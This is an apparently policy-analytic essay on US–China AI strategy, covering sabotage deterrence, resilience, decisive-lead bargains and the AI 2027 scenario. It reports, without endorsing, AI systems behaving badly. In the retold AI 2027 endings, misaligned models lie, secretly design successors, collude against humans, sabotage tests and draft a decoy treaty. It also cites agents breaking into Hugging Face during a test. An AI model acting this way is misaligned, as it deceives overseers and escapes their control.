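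Governments are generally most likely to carry out the kinds of attack that a project could survive. Missile strikes would do more damage, but leaders would be much less willing to order them. It is therefore hard to see how the chance of an attack and the chance that it works could both reach 95%.

In tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, participants playing the American and Chinese governments commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both projects continued at a slower pace. Abecassis had not yet seen a scenario in which even unrestricted cyberwar or missile strikes stopped AI development. These games are a small sample, and their designers had to decide how well sabotage would work. Still, they suggest that governments might come to accept sabotage as a routine part of racing.

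### Would losing the project hurt enough?

A believable threat can still fail to deter if the penalty is too small. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr that a state loses essentially as much by halting its own project as by having a rival sabotage it, since it loses the programme either way. If that is right, a sabotaged project in the example is worth 40 instead of 30, and racing is better than halting unless sabotage is certain to succeed.

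More generally, if winning is worth W, restraint R and a sabotaged project S, sabotage must have at least a (W − R)/(W − S) probability of success to deter. The table shows how much this threshold varies.

| Assumption | Winning | Restraint | Sabotaged project | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 100 | 40 | 30 | 86% |
| Losing the project costs no more than halting it | 100 | 40 | 40 | 100% |
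| The saboteur attacks other targets too | 100 | 40 | −20 | 50% |
| Winning is worth less | 60 | 40 | 30 | 67% |
| Winning is worth far more | 1,000 | 40 | 30 | 99% |
| Restraint is worth more | 100 | 60 | 30 | 57% |
| Restraint would probably let the rival win | 100 | 20 | 30 | No rate is enough |

All of these figures rest on the assumption that sabotage ends a project for good, but Abecassis expects it to cause only delay. In the starting example, if a sabotaged project has better than a one-in-seven chance of recovering and winning anyway, its expected value rises above 40. Racing is then better than restraint, and the threat fails to deter, even if every attack succeeds at first.

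A saboteur could make up for this by threatening targets unrelated to AI. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, as opposed to deterrence by denial, which relies on convincing a rival that its project will fail. In the table, punishment lowers the required success rate from 86% to 50%, but it also greatly increases the danger. Abecassis describes denial as more stable and worries that MAIM would have to abandon it, because sabotage alone cannot make failure likely enough.

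The value of winning is just as important. Leaders who believed that superintelligence would bring unlimited wealth or permanent security could value winning so highly that only near-certain failure would deter them. However, Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the military advantages of being first are easy to overstate, because opponents adapt and AI would face many of the obstacles that already make decisive victories rare in major wars. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could enable a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, because nobody could test such an attack realistically and the defender could use decoys, randomise its movements and keep its systems offline.

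If leaders accepted those arguments, they would be easier to deter from racing. But their rivals would also have less to fear from losing the race, and so less reason to risk a war by attacking. Fear of losing control, by contrast, would make a government less eager to build superintelligence and its rivals more willing to stop the project. Suppose a government values a superintelligence it controls at 100 and one that escapes its control at −100. If it sees a 20% chance of escape, it values building one at 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60.

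Abecassis also thinks that risk aversion might strengthen deterrence, because governments may avoid a gamble even when the average result favours it. In the starting example it helps only a little. Valuing each outcome at the square root of its points, a simple way to model risk aversion, lowers the threshold from 86% to 81%. A sabotaged project is only slightly worse than restraint, so even a cautious leader might take the chance. Risk aversion would matter much more if sabotage could lead to war.

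Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The state would have to put money and effort into protecting its project, which would slow it down. It might also choose less dangerous research methods if rivals saved their worst threats for an intelligence explosion. And if it hardened its project and rejected all talks, other countries would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". These are real benefits, but they would slow a race rather than deter one. In the last case, governments would also still have to decide whether to start a war, a decision that deterrence was supposed to spare them. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that it would come to this, because they do not believe a state that expected such a strong response would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences.

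### Would the balance hold?

Deterrence could also fail because each government fears the other's attack. Arnold describes a spiral in which a state strikes first because it expects its rival to strike as soon as superintelligence looks close. Mazarr, recalling the earlier critique with Rehman and Mueller, warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr also sees an incentive to move fast, since a state that finished its superintelligence before anyone attacked might be able to block the attack. The threat of sabotage could therefore make the race faster and more secret.

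Hendrycks and Khoja maintain that these pressures come from the race itself, and that agreed escalation ladders and better visibility into each other's AI projects would reduce them. That is plausible if both governments adopt the whole package. But threats are much easier to adopt than inspections, and if the governments adopt only the threats, they will face escalation without the safeguards meant to limit it.

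*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the same problem. In the simplest model, the United States and China would both achieve the most economic growth by cooperating, but sabotage is the better choice for each country whatever the other does. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds of play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

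Sabotage is central to Root's result, but the result counts against MAIM. If deterrence worked, the two countries would rarely attack, because the threat would be enough. In Root's simplest model they do attack, and both lose growth as a result. Root's finding about repeated play is also less hopeful than that of Abraham and colleagues, whose model allows lasting restraint if the payoffs in the rounds before AGI are high enough. Repetition helps only when the two countries have something to gain from continued peace.

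Even if MAIM worked, it would lengthen the period in which the two governments watched each other nervously. Sarah Kreps argues in the collection that this period before AGI is the most dangerous, because neither side knows what the other has, and that a faster and more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage takes the opposite view in the same volume, arguing that speed is already making companies cut corners on safety and security. The case for going faster is weak, because it depends on openness, which a race for dominance would probably destroy. But Kreps's argument is still a reason to think that a slowdown enforced by threats will be tense unless the two sides can see much more of each other's work.

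### Resilience as an alternative

Several of MAIM's critics would rather make sabotage pointless than easier. Mazarr calls this approach "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China might pledge not to attack each other's AI projects and cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Washington would gather as much intelligence as possible on foreign AI and keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. Most importantly, it would protect the rest of society as well as the AI industry, so that the country could absorb an attack or an AI accident and still retaliate.

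Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy is similar and also draws on the Cold War. It aims to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and to leave future leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Besides making its AI industry more resilient, the United States would develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly, so that a rival that made a breakthrough would not be tempted into aggression.

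One country can begin building resilience without the other's consent, and the benefits may outweigh the expense. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) compares scenarios in which AI accidents are a normal part of life, and finds that even a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive competitive edge.

Secrecy would make the threat of sabotage harder to rely on. Mazarr wants the United States to hide and disperse its own AI projects while learning as much as it can about China's. If China did the same, each country would have to guess how far the other had got. Mazarr expects progress to be gradual enough for this to be tolerable, but concedes that a single, profound threshold on the way to superintelligence could change everything.

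Protecting AI projects might also make deterrence less stable, because it could remove the mildest forms of sabotage first. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. A country that cannot protect its data centres against missiles may therefore be safer leaving them somewhat open to hackers.

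Resilience would help other countries survive smaller accidents, but it would not give them a way to stop a project that is about to lose control of its own AI. Neither RAND plan limits who may build superintelligence. These gaps may be acceptable to someone who expects the transition to be gradual, but they are serious for anyone who thinks one failed project could endanger everybody.

According to Delaney, a government that wanted MAIM to work would stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could monitor its projects and, if necessary, interfere, while one that preferred to race would protect its data centres and promise severe retaliation. Research on verification would help both, because it would let them change course and make a deal.

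Wildeford and Delaney describe the second policy without fully endorsing it. They would add secrecy about the state of American AI, so that China could not judge when or where to strike. They admit this is risky, but do not think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. This approach would also keep open the possibility of a decisive American victory.

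## Negotiating from a decisive lead

Wildeford and Delaney would protect American AI from sabotage partly so that the United States could still win outright. Some writers go further and treat winning as the first step towards a settlement. They propose that the United States and its allies first gain a clear advantage in AI, then offer China security and a share of the benefits if it accepts their terms on who may build superintelligence and how. AI 2027 imagines one such bargain, made while the United States is ahead.

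A treaty between near-equals can fail because either country might cheat. If the United States had a decisive lead, it could enforce the terms itself, so it would have much less to fear from Chinese cheating. China, however, would have no way to enforce the promises it had received.

### The two best-known versions

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay, in June 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that the United States and its allies should aim for a lead of about two years. That would let them slow down at the most dangerous moments, for example by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that they could control what came next. He expects that with a lead of only two months, they would rush through the intelligence explosion. Once it was clear that China could not win, Washington would offer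 a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. He hopes the offer would also give China a reason not to attempt a last-ditch attack.

Aschenbrenner thinks an earlier treaty would probably fail. Arms control worked in the 1980s, he argues, because both superpowers kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating. If a lead of a few months in AI could be decisive, a country would have far more to gain by breaking a treaty with a secret crash programme.

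Dario Amodei described an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment away from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War.

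The two offers differ on interference in China's politics, which matters to Beijing. Aschenbrenner promises to leave China's government alone. Amodei hoped that democracies with better AI would win the contest over information and give dissidents AI tools that their governments could not block. A promise of noninterference would presumably forbid much of that.

In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody could make them stop. He thought democracies could slow down slightly if they denied China chips and chip-making equipment for a few years. They could use the time gained to build AI more carefully and still finish comfortably ahead. In his view, a coalition that dominated AI could then contain autocracies and limit their worst uses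 of the technology. But he complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even export controls.

Lawfare reported in 2024 that Aschenbrenner was raising money for a fund built on the essay's thesis. According to Aalborg University, the fund, Situational Awareness LP, came to manage more than $1.5 billion. Both men therefore have a financial interest in rapid American progress, though this does not make their arguments wrong.

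The strategy depends on four premises:

- The United States and its allies can gain a large lead and keep it.
- They can control the AI that gives them the lead.
- China will not attack while the lead is growing.
- China will believe the offer when it comes.

### How large a lead?

Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten times the normal rate, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of military technology, close to the coalition's advantage.

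The actual lead is much smaller. If American models are four to seven months ahead, the same tenfold speed-up would put American military technology only about three to six years ahead of China's. Progress would have to run 34 to 60 times faster than normal for that lead to amount to 20 years. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could still be decisive if they separated roughly human-level AI from superhuman AI, since the leader might then be able to shut down its rival's armed forces by hacking. But such a short lead would leave hardly any time for the caution he considers essential.

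The compute gap is a better argument for the strategy, because it could widen a short lead once AI takes over AI research. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China had a reasonable chance of mass-producing good enough AI chips within a few years, and that it might build data centres and power plants faster than the United States. Chinese chip production has so far fallen well short of that. Scher and Thiergart (2024) accept in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that international cooperation might be unnecessary for a while if strict export controls and very strong security kept frontier AI inside the United States, because Washington could then control its development through domestic regulation alone.

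That level of security is a long way off. Aschenbrenner warned that China could steal the key algorithms or a finished model. If it stole an automated AI researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion and might get through it faster than the United States by taking less care.

Preventing the theft of American research may lead a rival to use force instead. Katzke and Futerman point out that very strict security would also concentrate the project in a few places, where a single attack could do more damage.

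### Racing could use up the time it is meant to gain

A lead gives the United States extra time only if China does not speed up in response. *Against racing to AGI* argues that China probably would, because an American race would persuade Beijing that it had to race too. The paper found little sign in mid-2025 that a race had begun. Governments were putting relatively little money into frontier models, researchers still moved between leading companies and countries, and many of the best models were open-weight.

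Suppose that the United States could reach superintelligence in 24 months without racing or in 12 by racing, and that China is six months behind. If the American race makes China race as well, China will get there in month 18. The United States can spend almost six months on extra safety work and still finish first, but it will then finish six months earlier than if neither country had raced. It would need a one-year lead to recover all the time lost by racing. But if China was going to race anyway, the United States loses nothing by racing, and a six-month lead is a clear gain.

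A payoff table in *Against racing to AGI* leads to a similar conclusion. Each country gets 3 points if both hold back. On the usual view, a country that races alone gets 4 points and its rival gets 0, but the paper lowers the 4 to 3 because winning might not bring domination. Racing alone is then no better than mutual restraint. If the rival races, a country still gets 1 point for racing and 0 for holding back. The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, and the paper takes no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens.

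Amodei is close to certain that authoritarian countries "would simply keep going" if the democracies stopped. That is plausible for a one-sided halt, but China might respond differently if the democracies offered to stop on the condition that it stopped too. Amodei doubts that such an offer could work, because he sees no meaningful way to enforce the agreement. His case for seeking a lead would therefore weaken if inspections turned out to be a practical way to verify compliance.

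### Controlling the winning system

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked the entente in *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024). He writes that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but that the race to AGI is a "suicide race", in which everyone loses if anyone crosses the finish line. He expects this outcome because companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

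Katzke and Futerman argue that a loss of control is more likely if the strategy's own assumptions are true, though they take no position on how likely it is. The sudden growth in ability that a decisive lead requires would leave little time to develop new methods of control, and methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on much stronger ones. Losing control would also be most dangerous with an AI that could defeat any army.

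Amodei and Aschenbrenner take this danger seriously too. In his 2026 essay, Amodei rejects the argument that powerful AI will inevitably seek power, because he thinks it treats an abstract story about incentives as proof. But he sees a real risk that AI will act against its developers' intentions, and both he and Aschenbrenner want a lead partly to gain time to reduce that risk. A lead could give developers enough time if they know roughly what to do and need another six months to do it. Tegmark does not believe that anyone has a workable plan, and if he is right, six more months would help little.

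Current systems give some reason for concern. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites cases in which AI systems knowingly violated the rules meant to constrain them, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026. These agents were far from superintelligent, and OpenAI is one of the companies the strategy would rely on to win.

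One commenter under Tegmark's essay thought the deeper disagreement was about which disaster is worse and which is more likely. The commenter said Amodei had estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5–25%, and suspected he would put the chance of permanent authoritarian rule at 50–75% if nobody acted to prevent it. Someone with these beliefs could reasonably favour a race. Suppose the two disasters are equally bad and cannot both happen, and that racing raises the chance of losing control from 10% to 25% but lowers the chance of permanent dictatorship from 60% to 30%. The total risk then falls from 70% to 55%. With these figures, racing is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of losing control above 40%. Tegmark expects racing to end in a loss of control, which would put that chance well above 40%.

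Tegmark proposes that each country permit AI tools that people can control and forbid AGI until its developers can show that it is safe, much as regulators treat medicines and aircraft. He thinks the United States and China would each do this out of self-interest, without needing a treaty at the start, and could then press other countries to follow. But the plan works only if both governments already believe that they would lose control of AGI. A government confident of keeping control would have a strong incentive to build AGI while its rival held back.

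### Would China wait?

China might attack before the American lead becomes decisive, and MAIM relies on this possibility. Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous" at this stage.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to build superintelligence without a serious risk of war. China might not realise how much superintelligence matters, but then the United States would have no reason to race against it. The United States might hide its progress, but the project's power use, supply chain and staff would probably reveal it. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, in which case the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. They also cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which countries that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

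Their list leaves out some possibilities. Chinese leaders might understand the importance of superintelligence but be unsure how close the United States was to building it. They might also fear nuclear war more than American domination. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a government might risk nuclear war anyway, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if its rival's AI was visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

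China would probably refuse Aschenbrenner's offer while it still hoped to win or catch up, and might attack once it had lost that hope. The United States would therefore have to make the offer between those two points, and American officials would have to judge from outside what Chinese leaders believed.

Amodei's version has a different timing problem. Persuading most of the world to join a coalition, until China stood nearly alone, could take many years, but in January 2026 Amodei thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away.

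### What if China refuses?

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* (2024), asks what a country would do with a lead of a year or two. It could hack Chinese AI projects on a massive scale, seek United Nations approval to bomb them, or share the technology to buy China off. It could also do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid growth while China caught up. Gwern suspects that governments would choose an easy stopgap over any plan that could make the lead last.

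The precedent for a decisive lead is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Gwern writes that the mathematician John von Neumann's idea of a nuclear attack on Moscow might at least have preserved the monopoly, but that the United States was never going to do it.

Aschenbrenner's deal is an answer to Gwern's question, but China could refuse it, and its choice would depend on what it expected the United States to do next. Suppose accepting the deal is worth 40 points to China. If China refuses, it gets 5 points if the United States uses its advantage to cripple it, and 50 if the United States holds back and lets it catch up. China does better to accept only if it sees more than a 22% chance of being crippled. It might put the chance lower than that if the American government were known for restraint. A government clearly willing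 to cripple China would easily pass the threshold, but China would then have good reason to doubt that it would respect Chinese independence later.

Both versions of the strategy also borrow from nuclear diplomacy. Aschenbrenner points to the non-proliferation regime, in which countries agreed not to build nuclear weapons in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology, and American military power backed the arrangement. Amodei compares the entente's offer to Atoms for Peace, an American programme from the 1950s that provided such help. These arrangements persuaded many countries not to build nuclear weapons but never got the Soviet Union or China to give theirs up, so they are a better model for dealing with smaller countries than with the main rival.

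### Why China might not believe the promise

The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) how two countries can go to war even when both would prefer a peaceful bargain. One cause is the commitment problem, which can lead a declining country to attack a rising one while the declining country still has the chance.

Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 points in total. China can disrupt the American project now, but the conflict would destroy 20 points, leaving China with 35 and the United States with 45. The United States offers China 40 points if it lets the project finish, and would keep the other 60. Both countries would do better under this deal than in a conflict.

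Once the lead is complete, however, the United States can hold China to 5 points and keep 95. It would gain 35 points by breaking its promise, and China could no longer punish it. China can foresee this, so it treats the promise of 40 as worth only 5 and disrupts the project instead, which gets it 35. A more generous offer would not help, because Washington would gain even more by breaking it (55 points if it had promised China 60).

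China may doubt American promises even if the leaders who make them are sincere, because it also has to consider who will hold power later. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States, and would make a coup far more likely to succeed. The official or company that ended up in control might never have promised China anything.

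American rhetoric makes the promise harder to believe. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, so an "eternal 1991" would alarm the Chinese Communist Party, and Katzke and Futerman cite the phrase as language that gives China and Russia clear reason to worry. In his 2026 essay, Amodei supports using intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within and raises the possibility that autocracy is unacceptable as a form of government once powerful AI exists. The magazine Current Affairs called this division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic". President Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports.

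The economic half of the offer gives some reason for optimism. If superintelligence made the United States enormously rich, it could share a great deal of wealth at little cost to itself, and would gain little by breaking its promise to share. Security is much harder to share. If the United States could disarm China, no amount of medicine or economic growth would protect China from a later president who decided to disarm it.

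### What could make the promise credible

China does not need certainty to accept the deal. If g is the chance that the promise holds, China can expect 40g + 5(1 − g) points, which is more than 35 once g is above about 86%. The United States could lower that threshold by delivering some of the 40 points in advance, in a form it could not take back.

| Points paid in advance | Points promised for later | How likely the promise must be to hold |
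|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 86% |
| 10 | 30 | 80% |
| 20 | 20 | 67% |
| 25 | 15 | 50% |
| 30 | 10 | No trust needed |

Small transfers would make little difference, and the United States would have to hand over most of China's share before finishing its superintelligence project. It could give China money or new medicines without losing much of its lead, but these would do little to protect China. Advanced chips or the newest models would protect it better, but would also help China catch up. Amodei rules out selling chips to China altogether, and compares it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

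Another option is to leave China able to defend itself. The United States might limit its missile defences, for example, or agree not to build systems for tracking Chinese submarines. Katzke and Futerman report that Chinese strategists already see stability as depending on mutual vulnerability. In the example, if China could secure 25 points even after a broken promise, it would accept the deal at a 67% chance that the promise held. But a more secure China would be harder to threaten, so the United States would have to rely more on what it could offer.

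AI itself might provide a guarantee, a possibility Delaney also considered. Scher and Thiergart discuss AI systems designed to refuse to violate international agreements. They think that, after a few years of serious research, this is probably feasible for systems like those of 2024 but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. The guarantee would therefore be hardest to provide when the United States had superintelligence, which is when China would need it most.

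A reliable share of the benefits for China would also make a mutual pause easier to agree on, because it would reduce what the United States stands to gain from coming first and what China has to fear from coming second. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the smaller the winner's advantage, the less harmful a loss of control has to be for both countries to prefer a pause.

### Letting the weaker country inspect the stronger one

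China could also demand checks on American AI before the lead became decisive. Scher and Thiergart describe such an arrangement in one of several short stories about futures they consider plausible but do not necessarily expect. In the story, an American company working with the US government develops AI that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and no other country manages to steal the system. Beijing fears that an intelligence explosion will follow and threatens war if American development continues.

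In the story, set in early 2026, the two governments make a "mostly one-directional" agreement to avoid a war that might become nuclear. China can verify that American AI development is moving slowly, while the United States checks much less in return because China has little compute to monitor. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the proceeds of American economic growth. No such agreement exists as of December, but the United States does have most of the world's AI compute.

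This arrangement avoids much of the commitment problem. China does not have to trust a promise about how the United States would use a decisive lead, because inspections are meant to prevent that lead. If inspectors found that American companies had sped up, China could still disrupt their projects and get its 35 points. The guarantee would last as long as inspectors could detect a violation in time and China's threat remained believable.

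For the United States, the agreement would reverse Aschenbrenner's plan. The leading country would accept limits on its own AI because its rival could still do it serious harm. If Washington thought the threat of war was a bluff, it would have little reason to agree. Washington would also worry that Chinese inspectors might steal technology or learn where to strike. It could reduce that risk by letting them count chips and measure activity without seeing the models.

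Washington would also need to know that China was not using the slowdown to catch up. China has far less compute, but its best models are only months behind, so a long American slowdown could erase the lead. Inspections would probably have to become mutual as Chinese compute grew.

An American government that expected to keep control of superintelligence would give up a great deal by signing a settlement. A government that feared losing control might want to slow down anyway, and accepting Chinese inspections would then be a modest concession in return for removing the threat of war.

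## The two deals in the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a forecast told as a story. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, through an intelligence explosion, and each of its two endings includes a deal between the United States and China. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, the blogger Scott Alexander, and their colleagues wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

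The AI Futures Project finished the race ending of AI 2027 first, then wrote the slowdown ending to show how things might go better from the same starting point. It recommends neither. It describes the slowdown ending as its best guess at how humanity could "muddle through", and thinks that ending is optimistic about alignment, the task of giving an AI the goals its developers intend. In July 2026 it published Plan A, which it does recommend.

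AI 2027 predicts that the race will end in war, a deal or effective surrender. The prediction assumes that the leading country will by default gain a decisive lead. Its rivals would press for an agreement to prevent this, and might go to war if they could not get one.

### Where the two endings divide

By August 2027 in the story, American companies have 70% of the world's AI compute, including OpenBrain's 20%. China has 10%, and DeepCent uses nearly all of it. AI has made OpenBrain's research 25 times faster and DeepCent's 10 times faster, and China is two months behind. Chinese officials raise the idea of arms control with American diplomats but make no progress, because the US government would rather extend its lead.

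OpenBrain's safety researchers then find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend, and is working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

### The race ending: a treaty between two misaligned systems

The committee keeps Agent-4, which secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. In November 2027 China's leader, afraid of both American power and misaligned AI, offers major concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that they shouldn't stop when they are winning, and the President agrees.

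In 2028 DeepCent's own misaligned system, DeepCent-2, recognises what Agent-5 is doing. The two systems agree to support each other against the humans. Each persuades its country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries give AI control of more of their armed forces.

By 2029 both governments want to end the arms race. They negotiate with extensive help from AI systems, which propose the treaty's central term. Both countries will replace Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 with a single successor, Consensus-1, which the two systems will design together. Each government believes it has ended the arms race and will get an AI that wants both Americans and Chinese to flourish.

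International monitors watch the replacement, but they cannot tell what Consensus-1's goals are. It inherits them from two systems whose goals did not include the welfare of either country. AI 2027 describes the treaty as a real compromise between the two AI systems, rather than the two countries, to avoid fighting each other. The treaty also leaves no other AI able to oppose Consensus-1. Consensus-1 spends some months curing diseases and building factories, then kills humanity with biological weapons in mid-2030.

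### The slowdown ending: a bargain behind Beijing's back

In this version the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying, and OpenBrain shuts it down and builds a less capable model whose reasoning people can read. OpenBrain uses what it learns from this model to align later ones. It loses its lead as a result, so the President uses emergency powers to transfer other American companies' compute to it. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times China's share.

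China now fears that the United States will gain a permanent lead. In December 2027 it seeks a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it cannot get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspection agency, but reach no agreement. Engineers in both countries think verification could work, but neither government is convinced, and neither wants to look as if it is giving in. Two months later OpenBrain's AI presents the President with several options, including a compromise with China, and the President decides to try to win outright.

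By April 2028 OpenBrain has an aligned superintelligence, Safer-4. It takes orders from a committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President.

At a summit in June, American diplomats tell their Chinese counterparts that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned, and offer to prove it if they can examine the model. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse, but they agree to run tests that Safer-4 has designed, on their own computers. DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that it sabotaged the tests, since it has been in charge of security at the data centres, but they cannot prove this.

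In July DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4. It admits that it does not care about China and wants only to accumulate power, compute and certain kinds of information. Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, so Safer-4 gets the rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. In exchange for a few percent more of those resources, DeepCent-2 agrees to help replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state.

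The two systems also write a decoy treaty for the public. Safer-4 reports the whole bargain to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. Both governments sign the decoy treaty and begin replacing their chips with new ones that can run only a jointly designed AI, again called Consensus-1. The overriding purpose of Consensus-1 is to enforce the secret bargain.

DeepCent-2 accepts little in return for giving up China because it places no value on China. The story doesn't give the exact split of space, but the two systems reach it by something like a game-theoretic calculation. If DeepCent-2's chance of winning a war matched its share of the two projects' compute, it would be about one in six. Any guaranteed share above a sixth would then be better for it than fighting, and a smaller share might be enough if a war would destroy some of the resources. A human government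 would have demanded much more, because it would also have cared about its own survival and its people.

### What China's leaders and people get

China's leaders think the treaty gives them nearly everything they want, including an end to the threat of war. They stay in power for about two years. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests break out, and the government's own AI sabotages its efforts to suppress them. A bloodless coup, planned for years by the American and Chinese AIs, is followed by elections. China's new government presumably joins other countries in a world federation that carries the United Nations' name but that the United States plainly controls.

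Ordinary people in China do better than their leaders. They get elections, and they share in a world where medicine is cheap and poverty is disappearing. But they have no say in the bargain that settles their future, and how well they live depends on the American committee. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the committee could plausibly give up its power to elected institutions or keep it indefinitely, so the American public cannot be sure of its position either.

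For a Chinese official, this hopeful ending is a strong argument against accepting Aschenbrenner's or Amodei's offer. In the scenario, Beijing accepts a peace treaty from a stronger United States and loses its independence two years later.

### How an AI could enforce a treaty

The plan to replace every AI with a jointly designed one is still an interesting answer to the commitment problem. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that anyone who can align a superintelligence to its developers' instructions could align it to a treaty instead. If a country broke the deal when 30% of its systems had been replaced, it would have to fight those replacements as well as all of its rival's systems. The new AI would also search for hidden data centres, so inspectors would not need to find every chip.

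The method works differently for a strong country and a weak one. Suppose strength is proportional to compute, and the United States has 50 units and China has 10. If Washington broke the deal at the 30% stage, it would have 35 units against 25 (the 15 of its own already replaced, plus China's 10), so it could still win. At 40%, each side would have 30 units, and after that Washington would be outmatched. If the two countries had started with equal compute, the first replacements would have put a defector at a disadvantage.

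China would therefore have to trust the United States until about 40% of the American systems had been replaced. This requires much less trust than relying on every future president. Replacing the most important chips first, as the two countries do in the scenario, would shorten the dangerous period.

The harder condition is that both governments must be able to confirm that the new AI will enforce the treaty they signed. Neither government can confirm this in the race ending, and the Chinese government cannot in the slowdown ending. Governments can rely on an AI to enforce a treaty only once someone has solved alignment and can prove it to a suspicious rival.

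### Why the deals come so late

Both treaties come after superintelligence exists, when at least one government depends on a misaligned AI for advice and cannot check that advice. Even reliable lie detectors for people might not help. White House officials could offer to repeat their warning about DeepCent-2 under a lie detector test, but Beijing would distrust an American detector, and DeepCent-2 could tamper with a Chinese one.

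The slowdown ending suggests the problem could have been avoided earlier. OpenBrain gets an AI it can trust by giving up several months of progress. DeepCent suspects its own model is misaligned, but it cannot risk slowing down while OpenBrain has five times its compute. If the talks in December 2027 had produced a mutual slowdown, DeepCent might have had time to do the same work, and China might have had a trustworthy adviser.

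AI 2027 forecasts that those talks would fail because of how politicians behave, and it gives no technical reason why they had to fail. Washington rejects Chinese overtures when it thinks it is winning, and by the time it signs a treaty, the AI systems are doing the real bargaining.

Compute largely decides the terms of that bargain. By late 2027 AI systems do all the AI research in both countries, so brilliant Chinese researchers can no longer make up for a shortage of chips. China's nuclear weapons also give it bargaining power, and its threats of war worry the White House. Those threats are much weaker in the slowdown ending because DeepCent-2, which is embedded in the Chinese military, has changed sides. A Chinese government with a loyal AI, or with no AI in its nuclear command, could have held out for a better deal with the same number of chips.

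### Would China really fall behind?

Many readers thought the scenario underestimated China. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, for example, gave China a better chance of matching or overtaking the United States. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* replies that compute matters most. It estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, and expects little change through 2027. Even if China pooled most of its chips in one project, that project would have about 10% of the world's compute, compared with 15–20% for the leading American company.

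China has more people than the United States and graduates twice as many doctoral students in science and engineering. The AI Futures Project argues that a two- to fourfold advantage in talent would make little difference, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model, a thousand times as many first-rate researchers would make progress only 25 times faster.

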